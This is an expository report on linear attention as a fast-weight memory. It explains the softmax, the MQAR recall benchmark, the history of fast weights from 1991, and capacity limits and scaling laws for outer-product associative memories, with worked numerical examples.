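# Linear attention as a fast-weight memory, and the limits of its in-context recall

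## Attention, recurrent memory and the recall task

Linear attention is a neural-network layer for reading text and other sequences. It stores what it has read in a single matrix of fixed size, which it changes slightly at every word. It is a variant of attention, the core mechanism of the transformer, the standard design for large language models. A transformer keeps a separate record of every word so far, so its memory grows with the text. Linear attention gives up these records so that each word takes the same amount of computation. The same arithmetic was called fast weight programming in the early 1990s, before the transformer existed, because one network writes the weights of another while it runs.

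Language models with a memory of this kind need relatively little compute to process long texts, but they tend to do worse than transformers when they have to reproduce a particular name, number or phrase from earlier in the text. The matrix may be too small, the items stored in it may interfere with one another, or training may fail to find good ways of using it. Mathematical proofs, small controlled experiments and tests of full language models support different explanations, and weighing them requires knowing what attention computes and how researchers measure recall.

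### From text to vectors

A language model estimates what comes next in a stretch of text. It works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A vocabulary typically has 30,000 to 50,000 entries. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word such as "centrifugation" may split into "centrif", "ug" and "ation".

The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned for that token in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, as Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Zoology*, a study of recall in language models. Each layer turns the sequence of vectors into a new sequence of the same length in two steps. A sequence mixer carries information between positions, and then a small network reworks the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix multiplication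 produces a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Training adjusts the numbers in all these matrices so that the model assigns higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. The matrices stay fixed after training, so the model has to store whatever it picks up from the current text in quantities it computes as it reads. The sequence mixer determines what those quantities are. Attention and linear attention are both sequence mixers. Arora and colleagues compare mixers by swapping one for another while trying to keep the rest of the network the same.

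### Softmax attention

An attention layer multiplies the vector of each token by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors. The key is an address to store something under, the value is the content to store, and the query is an address to look up. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, write the computation out one token at a time. Let k_i and v_i be the key and value of token i, and q_t the query of the current token t. The layer compares the query with every key so far and turns the results into weights:

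a_i = exp(k_iᵀ q_t) / Σ_j exp(k_jᵀ q_t), where j runs from 1 to t

Its output is the average of the values under those weights:

y_t = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_t v_t

The expression k_iᵀ q_t is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. It is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. The exponential makes every score positive and stretches the differences between them, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. Together the two operations are the softmax. (Working models also divide the scores by the square root of the key's length before they exponentiate, which changes nothing in the argument.)

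In a small example, three tokens have keys k_1 = (2, 0), k_2 = (0, 2) and k_3 = (1, 1), and values v_1 = (10, 0), v_2 = (0, 10) and v_3 = (5, 5). The third token's query is q_3 = (2, 0), and its dot products with the three keys are 4, 0 and 2. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 1 and 7.4, and dividing each by their sum, 63.0, gives weights of 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117. The output is about (9.25, 0.75), which is close to the first value. If the layer skipped the exponential and divided 4, 0 and 2 by their sum, the weights would be 0.67, 0 and 0.33, and the output would be (8.33, 1.67), which includes much more of the third value. The exponential therefore helps a single good match dominate many middling ones. Linear attention omits it, which makes a fixed-size memory possible.

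A layer normally runs several such lookups in parallel. Each lookup, called a head, has its own shorter keys, values and queries, and the layer joins the heads' outputs into one vector.

The keys and values of past tokens do not change, so a program running a transformer stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. If a key has d_k entries and a value has d_v, the cache of one head holds t(d_k + d_v) numbers after t tokens. With 64 entries in each, that is 128 numbers per token, or 12.8 million after 100,000 tokens, and a large model has many heads in each of many layers. Token t also needs t comparisons, so the total computing time rises with the square of the text's length. Irie and Gershman note that, in practice, this growth forces designers to fix a maximum length in advance, called the context window, and the model cannot access anything outside it.

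### A state that stays the same size

Recurrent networks are older than transformers and handle the past differently. In the classical form the network carries a vector s_t from each token to the next and updates it by a rule such as

s_t = σ(A s_{t−1} + B x_t)

where x_t is the vector of the new token, A and B are learned matrices that stay frozen after training, and σ is a simple fixed function that keeps the numbers within bounds. The vector s_t is the recurrent state. It is the network's only record of everything before the current token, and it has as many entries after 100,000 tokens as after ten.

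In linear attention, the state is a matrix W_t with d_v rows and d_k columns. It has more entries than the state vector of a classical recurrent network, but its size is also fixed. With keys and values of 64 entries each, the matrix has 4,096 entries. A transformer's cache grows by 128 entries per token, so it becomes larger than the matrix at the 33rd token.

The drawback of this saving is that a recurrent model has to compress the text before any query arrives, without knowing for certain what a later token will require. Attention keeps every pair and selects among them once the query has arrived. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, a study of one widely used recurrent model, call the fixed state "a double-edged sword" for this reason. The size of the drawback depends on the text, since a telephone directory needs much more room in the state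 than a page that mentions three names.

### Associative recall

Associative recall means retrieving an item from earlier in the text when its cue appears again. Arora and colleagues found an example in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. A man in a story has lunch at the Maison Bergey, and more than 700 tokens later the story mentions a waitress at "the Maison". The next word is "Bergey". A model needs the earlier passage to predict this word reliably, because general knowledge of French or restaurants would not supply the name.

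This ability is hard to measure on ordinary text because nobody can say for certain which words in a document require recall. Many repeated phrases are also so common that a model has already learned them in training. For example, it can predict "Obama" after "Barack" whether or not the name has appeared earlier in the document. Researchers therefore also use artificial tasks, in which they know the right answer and where it appears in the input.

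The version of the recall task in use until 2023 had one query per sequence. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", to which the answer is 2. Its test sequences were 20 tokens long, with a vocabulary of ten tokens, and random guessing scored 25 per cent. A two-layer attention model scored 100 per cent, a model built from the paper's own attention-free layer, H3, scored 99.8, and two earlier attention-free designs scored 86 and 78. Yet in real text, H3 and similar designs recalled far less well than transformers. Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang (2023) write in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* that this mismatch left them "totally stumped". They and their colleagues concluded that the test was at fault and wrote a harder one.

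### Multi-query associative recall

The harder test is multi-query associative recall, or MQAR. Half of the vocabulary serves as keys and the other half as values. Each sequence uses n different keys, chosen at random, and gives each a random value. These n pairs fill the first 2n positions, with each key directly before its value. Each key appears again later as a query, at varying distances, with padding tokens in between. At each query, the model has to output the value that followed that key at the start. Accuracy is the share of queries for which the model's most probable answer is the right value. Outputs at other positions do not count.

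Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that "key", "value" and "query" have two meanings here. They refer to tokens in the recall task and to vectors in an attention layer, which computes all three vectors for every token, whatever the token's role in the task.

Here is a short sequence with n = 3, built on the pattern of an example that Koren and colleagues give, in which letters are keys and digits are values:

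A 4 B 3 C 8 B 1 6 0 5 C 2 A 9 7

The first six tokens state the pairs. The seventh token, B, is a query, and the correct output is 3. The digit that follows it in the sequence, 1, is padding and does not affect the answer. The output should be 8 at the twelfth token, C, and 4 at the fourteenth, A. A model that outputs 3, 8 and 9 answers two of the three queries correctly and scores 67 per cent. The matching keys are 4, 7 and 13 positions before their queries, so a model cannot find all three by looking back a fixed distance.

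In the next sequence, B may go with 9 or may not occur at all. The program redraws the pairings for each sequence, so during training each key goes with every value about equally often, and the frozen weights can't store anything useful about which value a key will have in a new sequence. Arora and colleagues use a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, which gives 4,096 keys and V = 4,096 candidate values. Eight given keys can therefore be assigned values in 4,096⁸ ways, roughly 8 × 10²⁸, while the training set has 100,000 sequences. A large enough model might still memorize those 100,000, since it trains on them 64 times, but that would not improve its score on the 3,000 separate test sequences.

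Guessing can succeed more often than 1 time in 4,096. A model that stores which values occurred at the start, but not which key each belonged to, can pick one of them at random and be right about once in n tries, where n is the number of pairs. That gives 33 per cent with three pairs and less than 2 per cent with 64, so scores on short lists need to be interpreted with some care.

The older test was too easy mainly because its vocabularies were small. Arora and colleagues point out that they had fewer than 50 tokens, which is less than the number of entries in the model's vectors. A model can then give every token a direction at right angles to all the others, so no keys overlap. Koren and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer recurrent model with as many dimensions as there are tokens solves even MQAR without error. The *Zoology* experiments use thousands of tokens and vectors of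 64 to 512 entries, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some keys must overlap.

The single query mattered too, but more for some designs than for others. H3 and its relatives move information along the sequence with filters fixed by training, and these filters must handle each distance between a query and its match separately. A sequence with one query contains only one such distance, while an MQAR sequence contains many. For a recurrent memory, the number of queries matters less than n, the number of pairs. Even a single query at the end may concern any key, so the state has to hold all the pairs until then. Arora and colleagues' program can vary the number of pairs and the spread of distances separately, which makes it possible to tell the two difficulties apart.

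MQAR is a narrow test because it relies on exact matches between tokens, whereas reading real text often requires connecting a synonym or paraphrase to earlier text.

Transformers complete repeated sequences with induction heads (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*). These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, so "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" leads to "sat". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because the vector for "sat" initially contains nothing about "cat", so a head in an earlier layer must first copy each token into the position after it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) adds that large models also have heads that copy whole words, but that token-by-token heads are vital for copying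 nonsense, which is all that MQAR contains. A recurrent model needs the same preliminary step, since it cannot store the value 3 under the key B until both are at the same position. Many designs do this with a short convolution, a small filter ahead of the memory that mixes each token with the few before it.

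## Linear attention is a network that writes its own weights

A layer of a neural network is a matrix that multiplies its input. In linear attention, the matrix W_t multiplies the query, so it is also a layer. Unlike ordinary weights, which are fixed after training, the entries of W_t change with every token. A second set of weights, which does stay fixed after training, determines each change. Removing the softmax from a transformer's attention layer turns it into a network of this design.

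### The fast weight programmer of 1991

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, described two networks that process the same stream of inputs. Training gradually adjusts the weights of the slow network. The slow network's outputs are immediate changes to the weights of the fast network, which turns each input into the system's output. The fast network's weights depend on what the slow network has written so far, so they serve as a short-term memory, and the same input can lead to different outputs at different times. Schmidhuber argued that this design used storage more economically than recurrent networks, which kept information in their units, because most networks have many more weights than units.

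The most direct way to connect the two networks is to give the slow one an output for every fast weight. A fast matrix with 64 rows and 64 columns would need 4,096 outputs. Schmidhuber instead proposed one output for each unit where a fast connection starts and one for each unit where one ends, 128 in all. He called these two groups FROM and TO. Each fast weight changes by the product of the FROM output at its start and the TO output at its end. In present-day terms, the FROM outputs form a key k_t and the TO outputs form a value v_t. Together, these products form the outer product v_t k_tᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of v_t times the j-th entry of k_t.

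Suppose that each network has a single layer and that the changes simply add up. The whole system is then

k_t = P_k x_t and v_t = P_v x_t

W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = W_t x_t

where P_k and P_v hold the slow weights and W_0 is zero. Every step is differentiable. Training can therefore trace an error in the output back to the fast weights that caused it, and from there to the slow weights that wrote them, perhaps many steps earlier. Nobody has to tell the slow network what to store or when.

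Schmidhuber reports two small experiments. In the first, the inputs were events A, B and C, and the output had to switch on at the first B after an A. A system with one slow output per fast weight learned this within 300 time steps, and the outer-product version within 800. In the second, a car owner parked in one of three slots, and the system had to name the slot when a query unit came on later, after random distractions. A system with one slow output per fast weight, not the outer product, learned this within 6,000 steps. The results show that gradient descent can teach one network to write useful weights into another. They provide hardly any evidence about how well the outer product stores many pairs, since the fast network in the A-B-C task had only three weights. Schmidhuber presented the approach again in *Neural Computation*, as an alternative to recurrent networks (*Learning to Control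 Fast-Weight Memories*, 1992).

### Removing the softmax from attention

The derivation from the other side starts with the attention layer of a transformer. Write the keys of the first t tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix K_t, and their values as the columns of V_t. The product K_tᵀ q_t is then the list of all t dot products between the query and the keys, and softmax attention is

y_t = V_t softmax(K_tᵀ q_t)

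Deleting the softmax leaves

y_t = V_t (K_tᵀ q_t)

Three matrices in a row give the same product whichever pair one multiplies first, so the brackets can move:

y_t = (V_t K_tᵀ) q_t

The matrix in brackets has d_v rows and d_k columns however many tokens there are. Multiplied out, it is a sum with one outer product per token:

V_t K_tᵀ = v_1 k_1ᵀ + v_2 k_2ᵀ + … + v_t k_tᵀ

Call this sum W_t. The terms up to t − 1 make up W_{t−1}, and therefore

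W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = W_t q_t

These are the equations of the fast weight programmer, except that the fast weight matrix W_t multiplies a query instead of the raw input. The three matrices that compute keys, values and queries are the slow weights.

The exponential prevents this regrouping in ordinary attention, because exp(k_iᵀ q_t) cannot be written exactly as a dot product of two finite-dimensional vectors, one computed from the key alone and the other from the query alone.

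We can check the result with two pairs and a 2×2 matrix. Let k_1 = (1, 0) with v_1 = (3, 5), and k_2 = (0, 1) with v_2 = (2, 7). The first outer product has rows (3, 0) and (5, 0), and the second has rows (0, 2) and (0, 7). Their sum W_2 has rows (3, 2) and (5, 7), so its columns are v_1 and v_2. Multiplying W_2 by the query q = (0, 1) gives the second column, (2, 7), which is v_2. The attention sum gives the same result from the original list of pairs. The dot products of q with the two keys are 0 and 1, so the sum is 0 × (3, 5) + 1 × (2, 7) = (2, 7).

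The two calculations also agree when the query matches neither key. For q = (0.6, 0.8), the matrix gives (3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8, 5 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8) = (3.4, 8.6), and the attention sum gives the same vector, 0.6 × (3, 5) + 0.8 × (2, 7). In this example, the output equals a stored value only when the query equals one of the keys, which are at right angles and have length 1. Overlapping keys cause crosstalk, and the memory's capacity is the number of key-value pairs it can hold before that crosstalk matters.

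### Feature maps and the normalising vector

The last read-out, (3.4, 8.6), has a larger second entry than either stored value (5 and 7), so it is not an average of the two. Softmax attention always returns an average because its weights are positive and sum to 1. Linear attention can do the same with a feature map and a normalising vector.

A feature map φ is a function applied to keys and queries before the dot product, so the score of token i becomes φ(k_i)ᵀ φ(q_t). If all entries of φ are positive, all scores are positive too, and the layer can divide each by their total. The regrouping still works, because φ(k_i) depends on the key alone and φ(q_t) on the query alone:

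W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t φ(k_t)ᵀ

z_t = z_{t−1} + φ(k_t)

y_t = W_t φ(q_t) / (z_tᵀ φ(q_t))

The vector z_t is the running sum of the transformed keys, and its dot product with φ(q_t) equals the sum of all the scores. Storing z_t adds one number per column of W_t to the recurrent state. In the earlier three-token example, the keys were (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and the values were (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5). If φ leaves its input unchanged, W_3 has rows (25, 5) and (5, 25), and z_3 = (3, 3). For the query (2, 0), multiplying by W_3 gives (50, 10), and the normaliser is 6. Their quotient is (8.33, 1.67), the same output that the attention formula gave without its exponential.

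Katharopoulos and colleagues put the method into this form in 2020 and called their model the linear transformer. Its feature map, as Irie and Gershman describe it, acts on each entry x separately and returns x + 1 if x is positive and eˣ otherwise. An entry of 2 becomes 3, and an entry of −1 becomes about 0.37.

Other designs choose φ so that the scores come close to those of the softmax. The obstacle is the size of the vectors. One can write the exponential of a dot product as an endless sum:

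exp(kᵀq) = 1 + kᵀq + (kᵀq)²/2 + (kᵀq)³/6 + …

Each power is a dot product between longer vectors. For instance, (kᵀq)² is the dot product of two lists, one containing every product of two entries of k and the other containing the same products for q. For a key with 64 entries, the list has 4,096 products for the second power and 262,144 for the third. An exact match would need a memory with infinitely many columns. In 2021, Choromanski et al. and Peng et al. instead approximated the sum with a limited number of randomly drawn features, but Irie and Gershman judge that such approximations do not perform well in practice.

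Many later models also drop the division, which Irie and Gershman call unnecessary in practice. They recommend multiplying each entry x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which leaves large positive entries almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, and then scaling the whole vector to length 1. Some entries remain slightly negative, so the scores are no longer guaranteed to be positive, but this does little harm when the scores aren't divided by their sum.

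### Where the identity stops

The softmax is the largest difference between linear attention and a working transformer. In the two-pair example, the query (0.6, 0.8) is slightly closer to the second key, and the softmax gives the second value a weight of 0.55. If the query is ten times as long, the weight rises to 0.88, and at fifty times the length it exceeds 0.999. A transformer can therefore learn to turn a slight difference in match into a nearly exact choice by lengthening its queries or keys. In linear attention with the normaliser and no feature map, the second weight is 0.57 at every query length, because the length cancels in the division. Without the normaliser, a longer query only makes the output longer.

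Irie and Gershman conclude from the identity that transformers owe their advantage in recall to the growing cache and the softmax together. Without the softmax, an attention layer can keep every key and value it has computed and still produce only outputs that a fixed-size matrix could also produce. The identity holds between a fast weight programmer and a transformer without the softmax, so it doesn't establish how well linear attention imitates a normal transformer.

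There are also differences from the system of 1991. Schmidhuber's experiments did not use plain addition. After each change Δ, a fast weight w took the new value

1 / (1 + exp(−10(w + Δ − 0.5)))

which always lies between 0 and 1. Under this rule a weight close to 0 or to 1 stays there when the slow network writes nothing, and a large enough change flips it from one end to the other. The weight behaves like a light switch, which suits a task where only the latest event matters. Since the function acts on the entire weight at every step, though, the matrix is no longer a sum of outer products, and nobody can unroll it into an attention formula. Schmidhuber's general definition permitted any differentiable update, plain addition included. Linear attention is thus a member of the family he defined, but it isn't the same computation as the networks in those experiments.

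His fast network also computed its output at step t using W_{t−1}, before that step's change took effect. Linear attention updates its weights before reading from them, so a token can retrieve its own value.

The separate query matters more for recall. In the 1991 system, the fast network received the input x_t directly, while linear attention first multiplies x_t by a learned matrix P_q. Suppose a short convolution has mixed the tokens B and 3 into one vector at the position of the 3. P_k can extract the part that came from B as the key, and P_v can extract the part that came from 3 as the value. When B appears again, it is the current token and occupies a different part of the mixed vector. P_q can learn to extract that part and map it to the same key. If the fast matrix multiplied the mixed vector directly, the rest of the vector's contents would also act as part of the query.

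Linear attention is also a narrow case of a fast weight programmer, which *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) defines as any slow network that continually reprograms a fast network of arbitrary design. In the linear transformers of the time, both networks had one layer and no recurrent connections of their own, and the paper explores versions that add them.

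### Parallel form and recurrent form

The position of the brackets also decides how a computer carries out the work. During training the whole text is available from the start, so a program can compute the queries, keys and values of all T tokens at once and store them as the columns of Q, K and V. Then

Y = V (M ⊙ (KᵀQ))

gives every output in one go. KᵀQ is the T × T table of all dot products. The mask M has a 1 wherever the key comes no later than the query and a 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, which removes all scores from future tokens. This is the parallel form. It costs about T²(d_k + d_v) multiplications, but they make up a few large matrix products, which graphics processors compute very quickly.

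The recurrent form updates W_t one token at a time and needs about 2d_k d_v multiplications per token. For a text of 4,096 tokens, with keys and values of 64 entries, one head performs about 34 million multiplications in the recurrent form and 2.1 billion in the parallel form. But the recurrent form is a poor choice for training, because each step cannot start until the previous one finishes, which leaves most of the processor idle. A straightforward program would also store all 4,096 versions of the matrix to compute the training adjustments, and Irie and Gershman warn that this can easily exceed the memory of a graphics processor.

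They describe a compromise that is now standard, which cuts the text into chunks. Within a chunk, the program uses the parallel form, and it carries the matrix W from each chunk to the next:

Y_c = W Q_c + V_c (M ⊙ (K_cᵀ Q_c))

W ← W + V_c K_cᵀ

The first term of Y_c reads what earlier chunks stored, and the second handles token pairs within the current chunk. With chunks of 64 tokens, the example needs about 67 million multiplications and 64 consecutive steps. The number of multiplications grows in proportion to the text's length. The outputs are the same as before, apart from rounding.

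During generation, however, the model produces tokens one at a time and each depends on the last, so it can't process them in parallel. The recurrent form is clearly better here. For the 100,000th token, a linear-attention head with 64-entry keys and values performs 8,192 multiplications, the same number as for the first, while a softmax head needs 12.8 million for its dot products and weighted sum. Softmax attention can also process a whole text in parallel during training, but it has no recurrent form with a fixed-size matrix to use for generation.

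### From given patterns to learned ones

Outer-product memories are much older than the networks that learn to use them. Kohonen's 1972 correlation matrix memory stored a pair of patterns by adding their outer product to a matrix, and retrieved a pattern by multiplying the matrix by a cue. Irie and Gershman trace similar devices back to the 1960s. The experimenter supplied the patterns for these memories. If two cues overlapped, retrieval mixed the patterns stored with them, and the system had no way to replace the cues with better ones. Smolensky's 1990 tensor products used the outer product to bind symbols, such as the filler "Mary" to the role "subject", and represented a structure as the sum of these bindings. The designer had to fix a vector for each role and filler in advance.

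Fast weights came from a separate line of work by researchers who objected that ordinary networks had fixed connections. Von der Malsburg proposed in 1981 that the effective strength of a connection is the product of a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part. In 1987, Hinton and Plaut added the two parts instead of multiplying them. According to Irie and Gershman, neither proposal included a way to learn how the fast part should change. Hinton and Plaut trained both parts by the same gradient descent, only with a higher learning rate for the fast part.

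Schmidhuber combined changing weights with outer products and let gradient descent choose the patterns. akmaier's blog post *Five Months in Munich* dates Schmidhuber's first report on the idea to 26 March 1991. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) describes the keys and values of such a system as "self-invented" activation patterns. Learning these patterns is the decisive addition for recall, because a network that sets its own addresses can learn to separate the items it will need to distinguish.

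Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, gave a recurrent network a second memory. At each step the network multiplied this matrix by a decay rate of 0.95 and added half the outer product of its own state vector s_t with itself. In this report's notation, the update is

W_t = 0.95 W_{t−1} + 0.5 s_t s_tᵀ

They showed that multiplying W_t by a vector equals attending to all earlier states, each weighted by its dot product with that vector and by how recent it is. This is the regrouping argument in reverse, going from the matrix to attention, and it came a year before the transformer. They used the result to train on many sequences at once, by computing with the list of earlier states.

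They tested the network on an early, single-query version of the recall task, with strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c". With 20 recurrent units, the network with fast weights made errors on 1.8 per cent of strings, and an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, made errors on 60.8 per cent. With 50 units the LSTM's error rate fell to 1.9 per cent, and with 100 neither network made any errors. The comparison favours fast weights because it gives both networks the same number of units but different amounts of memory. An LSTM with 20 units carries 40 numbers from step to step, while the fast-weight network carries 20 plus a matrix of 400. The experiment is good evidence that a matrix adds storage with few extra units or trained weights, but it doesn't show that a matrix stores more information per number.

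de Brébisson and Vincent (2016), in *A Cheap Linear Attention Mechanism with Fast Lookups and Fixed-Size Representations*, started from attention and removed the softmax to save computation. They had in mind systems that answer a great many questions about the same documents. Their network compressed each document into one matrix, the sum of s_t s_tᵀ over its words, so the cost of a question no longer depended on the document's length. They tested this on fill-in questions about CNN news articles, with state vectors of 100 entries and documents of about 750 words. Softmax attention was the most accurate and a model without attention the least. The linear version came in between, and it improved when the network could scale each entry of s_t before storing it.

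Both 2016 papers use the same vector as key and value. A matrix built from terms s sᵀ is symmetric, so it returns stored states that resemble the query and cannot link an address to unrelated content. To associate c with 9, both must first be in the same state vector. The 2020 linear transformer removed this restriction by adopting the transformer's separate keys and values, and it also kept the transformer's parallel training. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber then identified it with the outer-product networks of 1991. They also inferred a limit on its capacity and replaced addition with the delta rule, which corrects a stored value before writing.

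The algebra has been familiar in machine learning since at least 1964. Irie and Gershman cite work by Aizerman and colleagues on the perceptron, an early learning machine. One can store a perceptron as a weight vector, which is a weighted sum of its training examples, and linear attention uses this form. One can also store the examples as a list and compare each new input with them, as attention without the softmax does.

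### Pairs in the text and facts in the trained weights

Ordinary training also writes outer products. When gradient descent adjusts a layer, it adds the outer product of an error vector and the layer's input, scaled by the learning rate. Irie and Gershman describe a construction by von Oswald and colleagues that makes the parallel exact. Suppose a layer's weights start at zero, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate 1 reduces half the squared error on n pairs of an input k_i and a target v_i. The layer's weights are then v_1 k_1ᵀ + … + v_n k_nᵀ. Linear attention builds the same matrix in one pass over the pairs. In this sense the slow weights of a linear-attention layer train the fast ones, although a single step from zero rarely fits the pairs as well as many steps would.

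A language model therefore holds associations in two places. Its slow weights may link "France" to "Paris" because the two appeared together in thousands of training documents, each of which adjusted the weights slightly. This link exists before the model reads a text, and reading doesn't change it. The fast matrix starts at zero with each new text. It can link "the Maison" to "Bergey" after a single mention, and the link disappears when the text ends. Researchers call both kinds of storage associative memory, but results about one need not apply to the other. The number of facts a model can learn in training depends on its number of slow weights, which is in the billions for large models. The pairs in an MQAR sequence, by contrast, have to fit into the fast matrices if linear attention is the model's only sequence mixer.

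## How many pairs a sum of outer products can hold

Each outer product changes the whole matrix, so every stored pair affects the read-out of the others. After n pairs the memory is W = v_1 k_1ᵀ + … + v_n k_nᵀ. If all keys have length 1 and the query equals k_i, the read-out is

W k_i = v_i + Σ_{j≠i} (k_jᵀ k_i) v_j

The first term is the wanted value, and the sum is the crosstalk, which contains every other stored value scaled by the overlap between its key and the query. The number of pairs that fit depends on how accurate the read-out has to be, and two reasonable standards give very different numbers.

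### Exact read-out

For W k_i to equal v_i whatever the stored values are, the overlap k_jᵀ k_i between any two different keys must be zero. The keys must then be orthogonal, and a space with d_k dimensions has at most d_k orthogonal directions. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* derives the capacity limit of linear attention from this fact. If more than d_k pairs are stored, some read-outs must contain errors.

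This limit applies to recalling every pair exactly, and it does not depend on d_v. A head with a 128×128 matrix can store 128 pairs with exact recall. Doubling the length of the values would double the size of the matrix, but it still could not hold more pairs. A matrix built in some other way could return exact values for overlapping keys, as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others. It would also be limited to d_k pairs, because any further key would be a weighted sum of the earlier ones, and their values would already determine its read-out.

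### Best match among V candidates

A language model rarely needs to recover the exact value vector, because its last step is to score every entry in the vocabulary, and the right value only has to score higher than the other candidates. For example, the keys k_1 = (1, 0) and k_2 = (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6. If they are stored with the values v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0, 1), reading with k_1 returns (1, 0.6) rather than v_1. The dot product of this result with v_1 is 1 and with v_2 is 0.6, so v_1 still scores higher.

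Suppose all keys and values are random vectors of length 1, and the model scores each candidate u by uᵀ W k_i. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/d. Stored pair j adds (k_jᵀ k_i)(uᵀ v_j) to the score of u. This is a product of two independent numbers with variances 1/d_k and 1/d_v, so its variance is 1/(d_k d_v), or 1/M. Together, the n pairs add noise with variance n/M to each score, and the right value's score gets an extra 1.

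The right value has V − 1 competitors. The largest of V normally distributed numbers with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 ln V), so the right value should win as long as

1 > √(n/M) · √(2 ln V), which means n < M/(2 ln V)

For a 128×128 matrix, M is 16,384. With V = 32,000, ln V is 10.37, so the limit is 16,384/20.75, or about 790 pairs, which is about six times the exact limit. At this load the crosstalk vector is about 2.5 times as long as the wanted value, but it is spread over 128 dimensions, so only a small part points towards any one candidate.

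The figure of 790 is the limit for a typical pair. At that limit, a wrong value outscores the right one about half the time, because the right value's own score is noisy too. Recalling every pair correctly requires storing far fewer pairs. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives both thresholds for a d×d memory in which the n stored values are also the only candidates, so that V = n. A typical pair is recalled correctly once d² exceeds 2n ln n, which is the limit just derived with n in place of V. For the plain sum to recall every pair correctly, d² has to exceed 8n ln n.

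The factor of four arises because, among n queries, the most that crosstalk takes from a right value is about as large as the most it adds to a wrong one. The gap of 1 therefore has to cover twice as many standard deviations, and halving the standard deviation means storing a quarter as many pairs for a given logarithm. For d = 128, the two conditions give about 1,160 pairs and 350 pairs. Both are limits for very large matrices, so they are only rough guides at this size.

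### A scaling law for recall

Koren and colleagues turned the crosstalk calculation into a formula for how often recall succeeds, and compared it with trained models. Their simplified version of Mamba is a linear-attention layer behind a short convolution that joins each token to the one before it. For a single query after n facts, the probability of the right answer is

p ≈ Φ(√(M/n) − √(2 ln V))

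where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below x. M is again d_k d_v, with d_v the length of the token embeddings. (The layer's actual state is twice as large, because it stores both halves of each joined vector. The half that came from the earlier token does not contribute to the answer.)

For a given reliability, the required memory grows in proportion to the number of pairs and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so a vocabulary of a million needs only about twice as much memory as one of a thousand. For the 128×128 head and 32,000 candidates, the formula gives 50 per cent recall at 790 pairs, 90 per cent at about 480 and 99 per cent at about 346. At 250 pairs, the chance of recalling every pair correctly is about 95 per cent if errors are independent.

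A refined version replaces M/n with M/(an + d_k). The d_k term accounts for the pair being retrieved, since the right value slightly resembles some of the wrong candidates. The factor a is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 in MQAR, because the layer keeps writing while it answers and some of the random padding forms accidental key-value pairs. In the example, the d_k term lowers the 50 per cent point from 790 to about 660 pairs. However, √(2 ln V) is 4.55 for 32,000 candidates, while a more accurate estimate of the largest of that many normal variables is 4.02. With both corrections, the 50 per cent point is about 890, so the simple limit is a fair estimate of the memory size needed, though not a precise count.

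All of this is an average-case calculation, which relies on crosstalk terms having both signs and largely cancelling. Koren and colleagues also prove a worst-case version, which guarantees the right answer for every query in every possible sequence. Their proof uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma: V unit vectors can fit into d dimensions with no two overlapping by more than ε if d is at least about 4 ln V/ε². In the worst case, the n crosstalk terms all have the largest permitted size and the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to n instead of √n. This requires √M to grow in proportion to n ln V, and M in proportion to n² (ln V)².

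For a single query, their explicit condition is

ε_k + ε_v + 2n ε_k ε_v < 1/2

where ε_k and ε_v are the largest overlaps among keys and among values. This is much too cautious for choosing the size of a model. With 128 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000, both overlaps are 0.57, and the condition fails for even one pair. For 790 pairs it would require keys and values of about 141,000 entries each, although 32,000 entries are enough to put every token at right angles to every other. The average-case law is the useful one, and its growth with n ln V can't be improved on, since an information-theoretic bound of the same form holds for any memory of fixed size.

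To test the law, Koren and colleagues trained single-layer models with many combinations of d_k and d_v on lists of 16 facts, with a vocabulary of 1,024. Recall improved gradually from failure to near perfection as the matrix grew. When plotted against √(M/(an + d_k)), the results for matrices of different shapes fell close to the single predicted curve. Stacked layers pooled their memory, so accuracy was about 38 per cent whether the model had one layer with 12-entry keys, two with 6-entry keys, three with 4-entry keys or four with 3-entry keys. Extra heads helped only when each had its own keys and queries as well as its own values.

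The full Mamba layer, with its gates and nonlinear functions, followed the same curve once a was reduced to about 5/8. Koren and colleagues chose that number to fit the data, so the result supports the shape of the law but does not test its constant. A larger experiment with the linear model showed a clearer discrepancy. It used 75-entry keys, 150-entry embeddings, 250 to 1,000 facts and vocabularies from 1,000 to 50,000. When they applied the inverse of Φ to the accuracies, recall declined with vocabulary size 18 to 56 per cent more steeply than predicted. Extrapolating with the formula from a small vocabulary would therefore overestimate the same model's recall on a large one.

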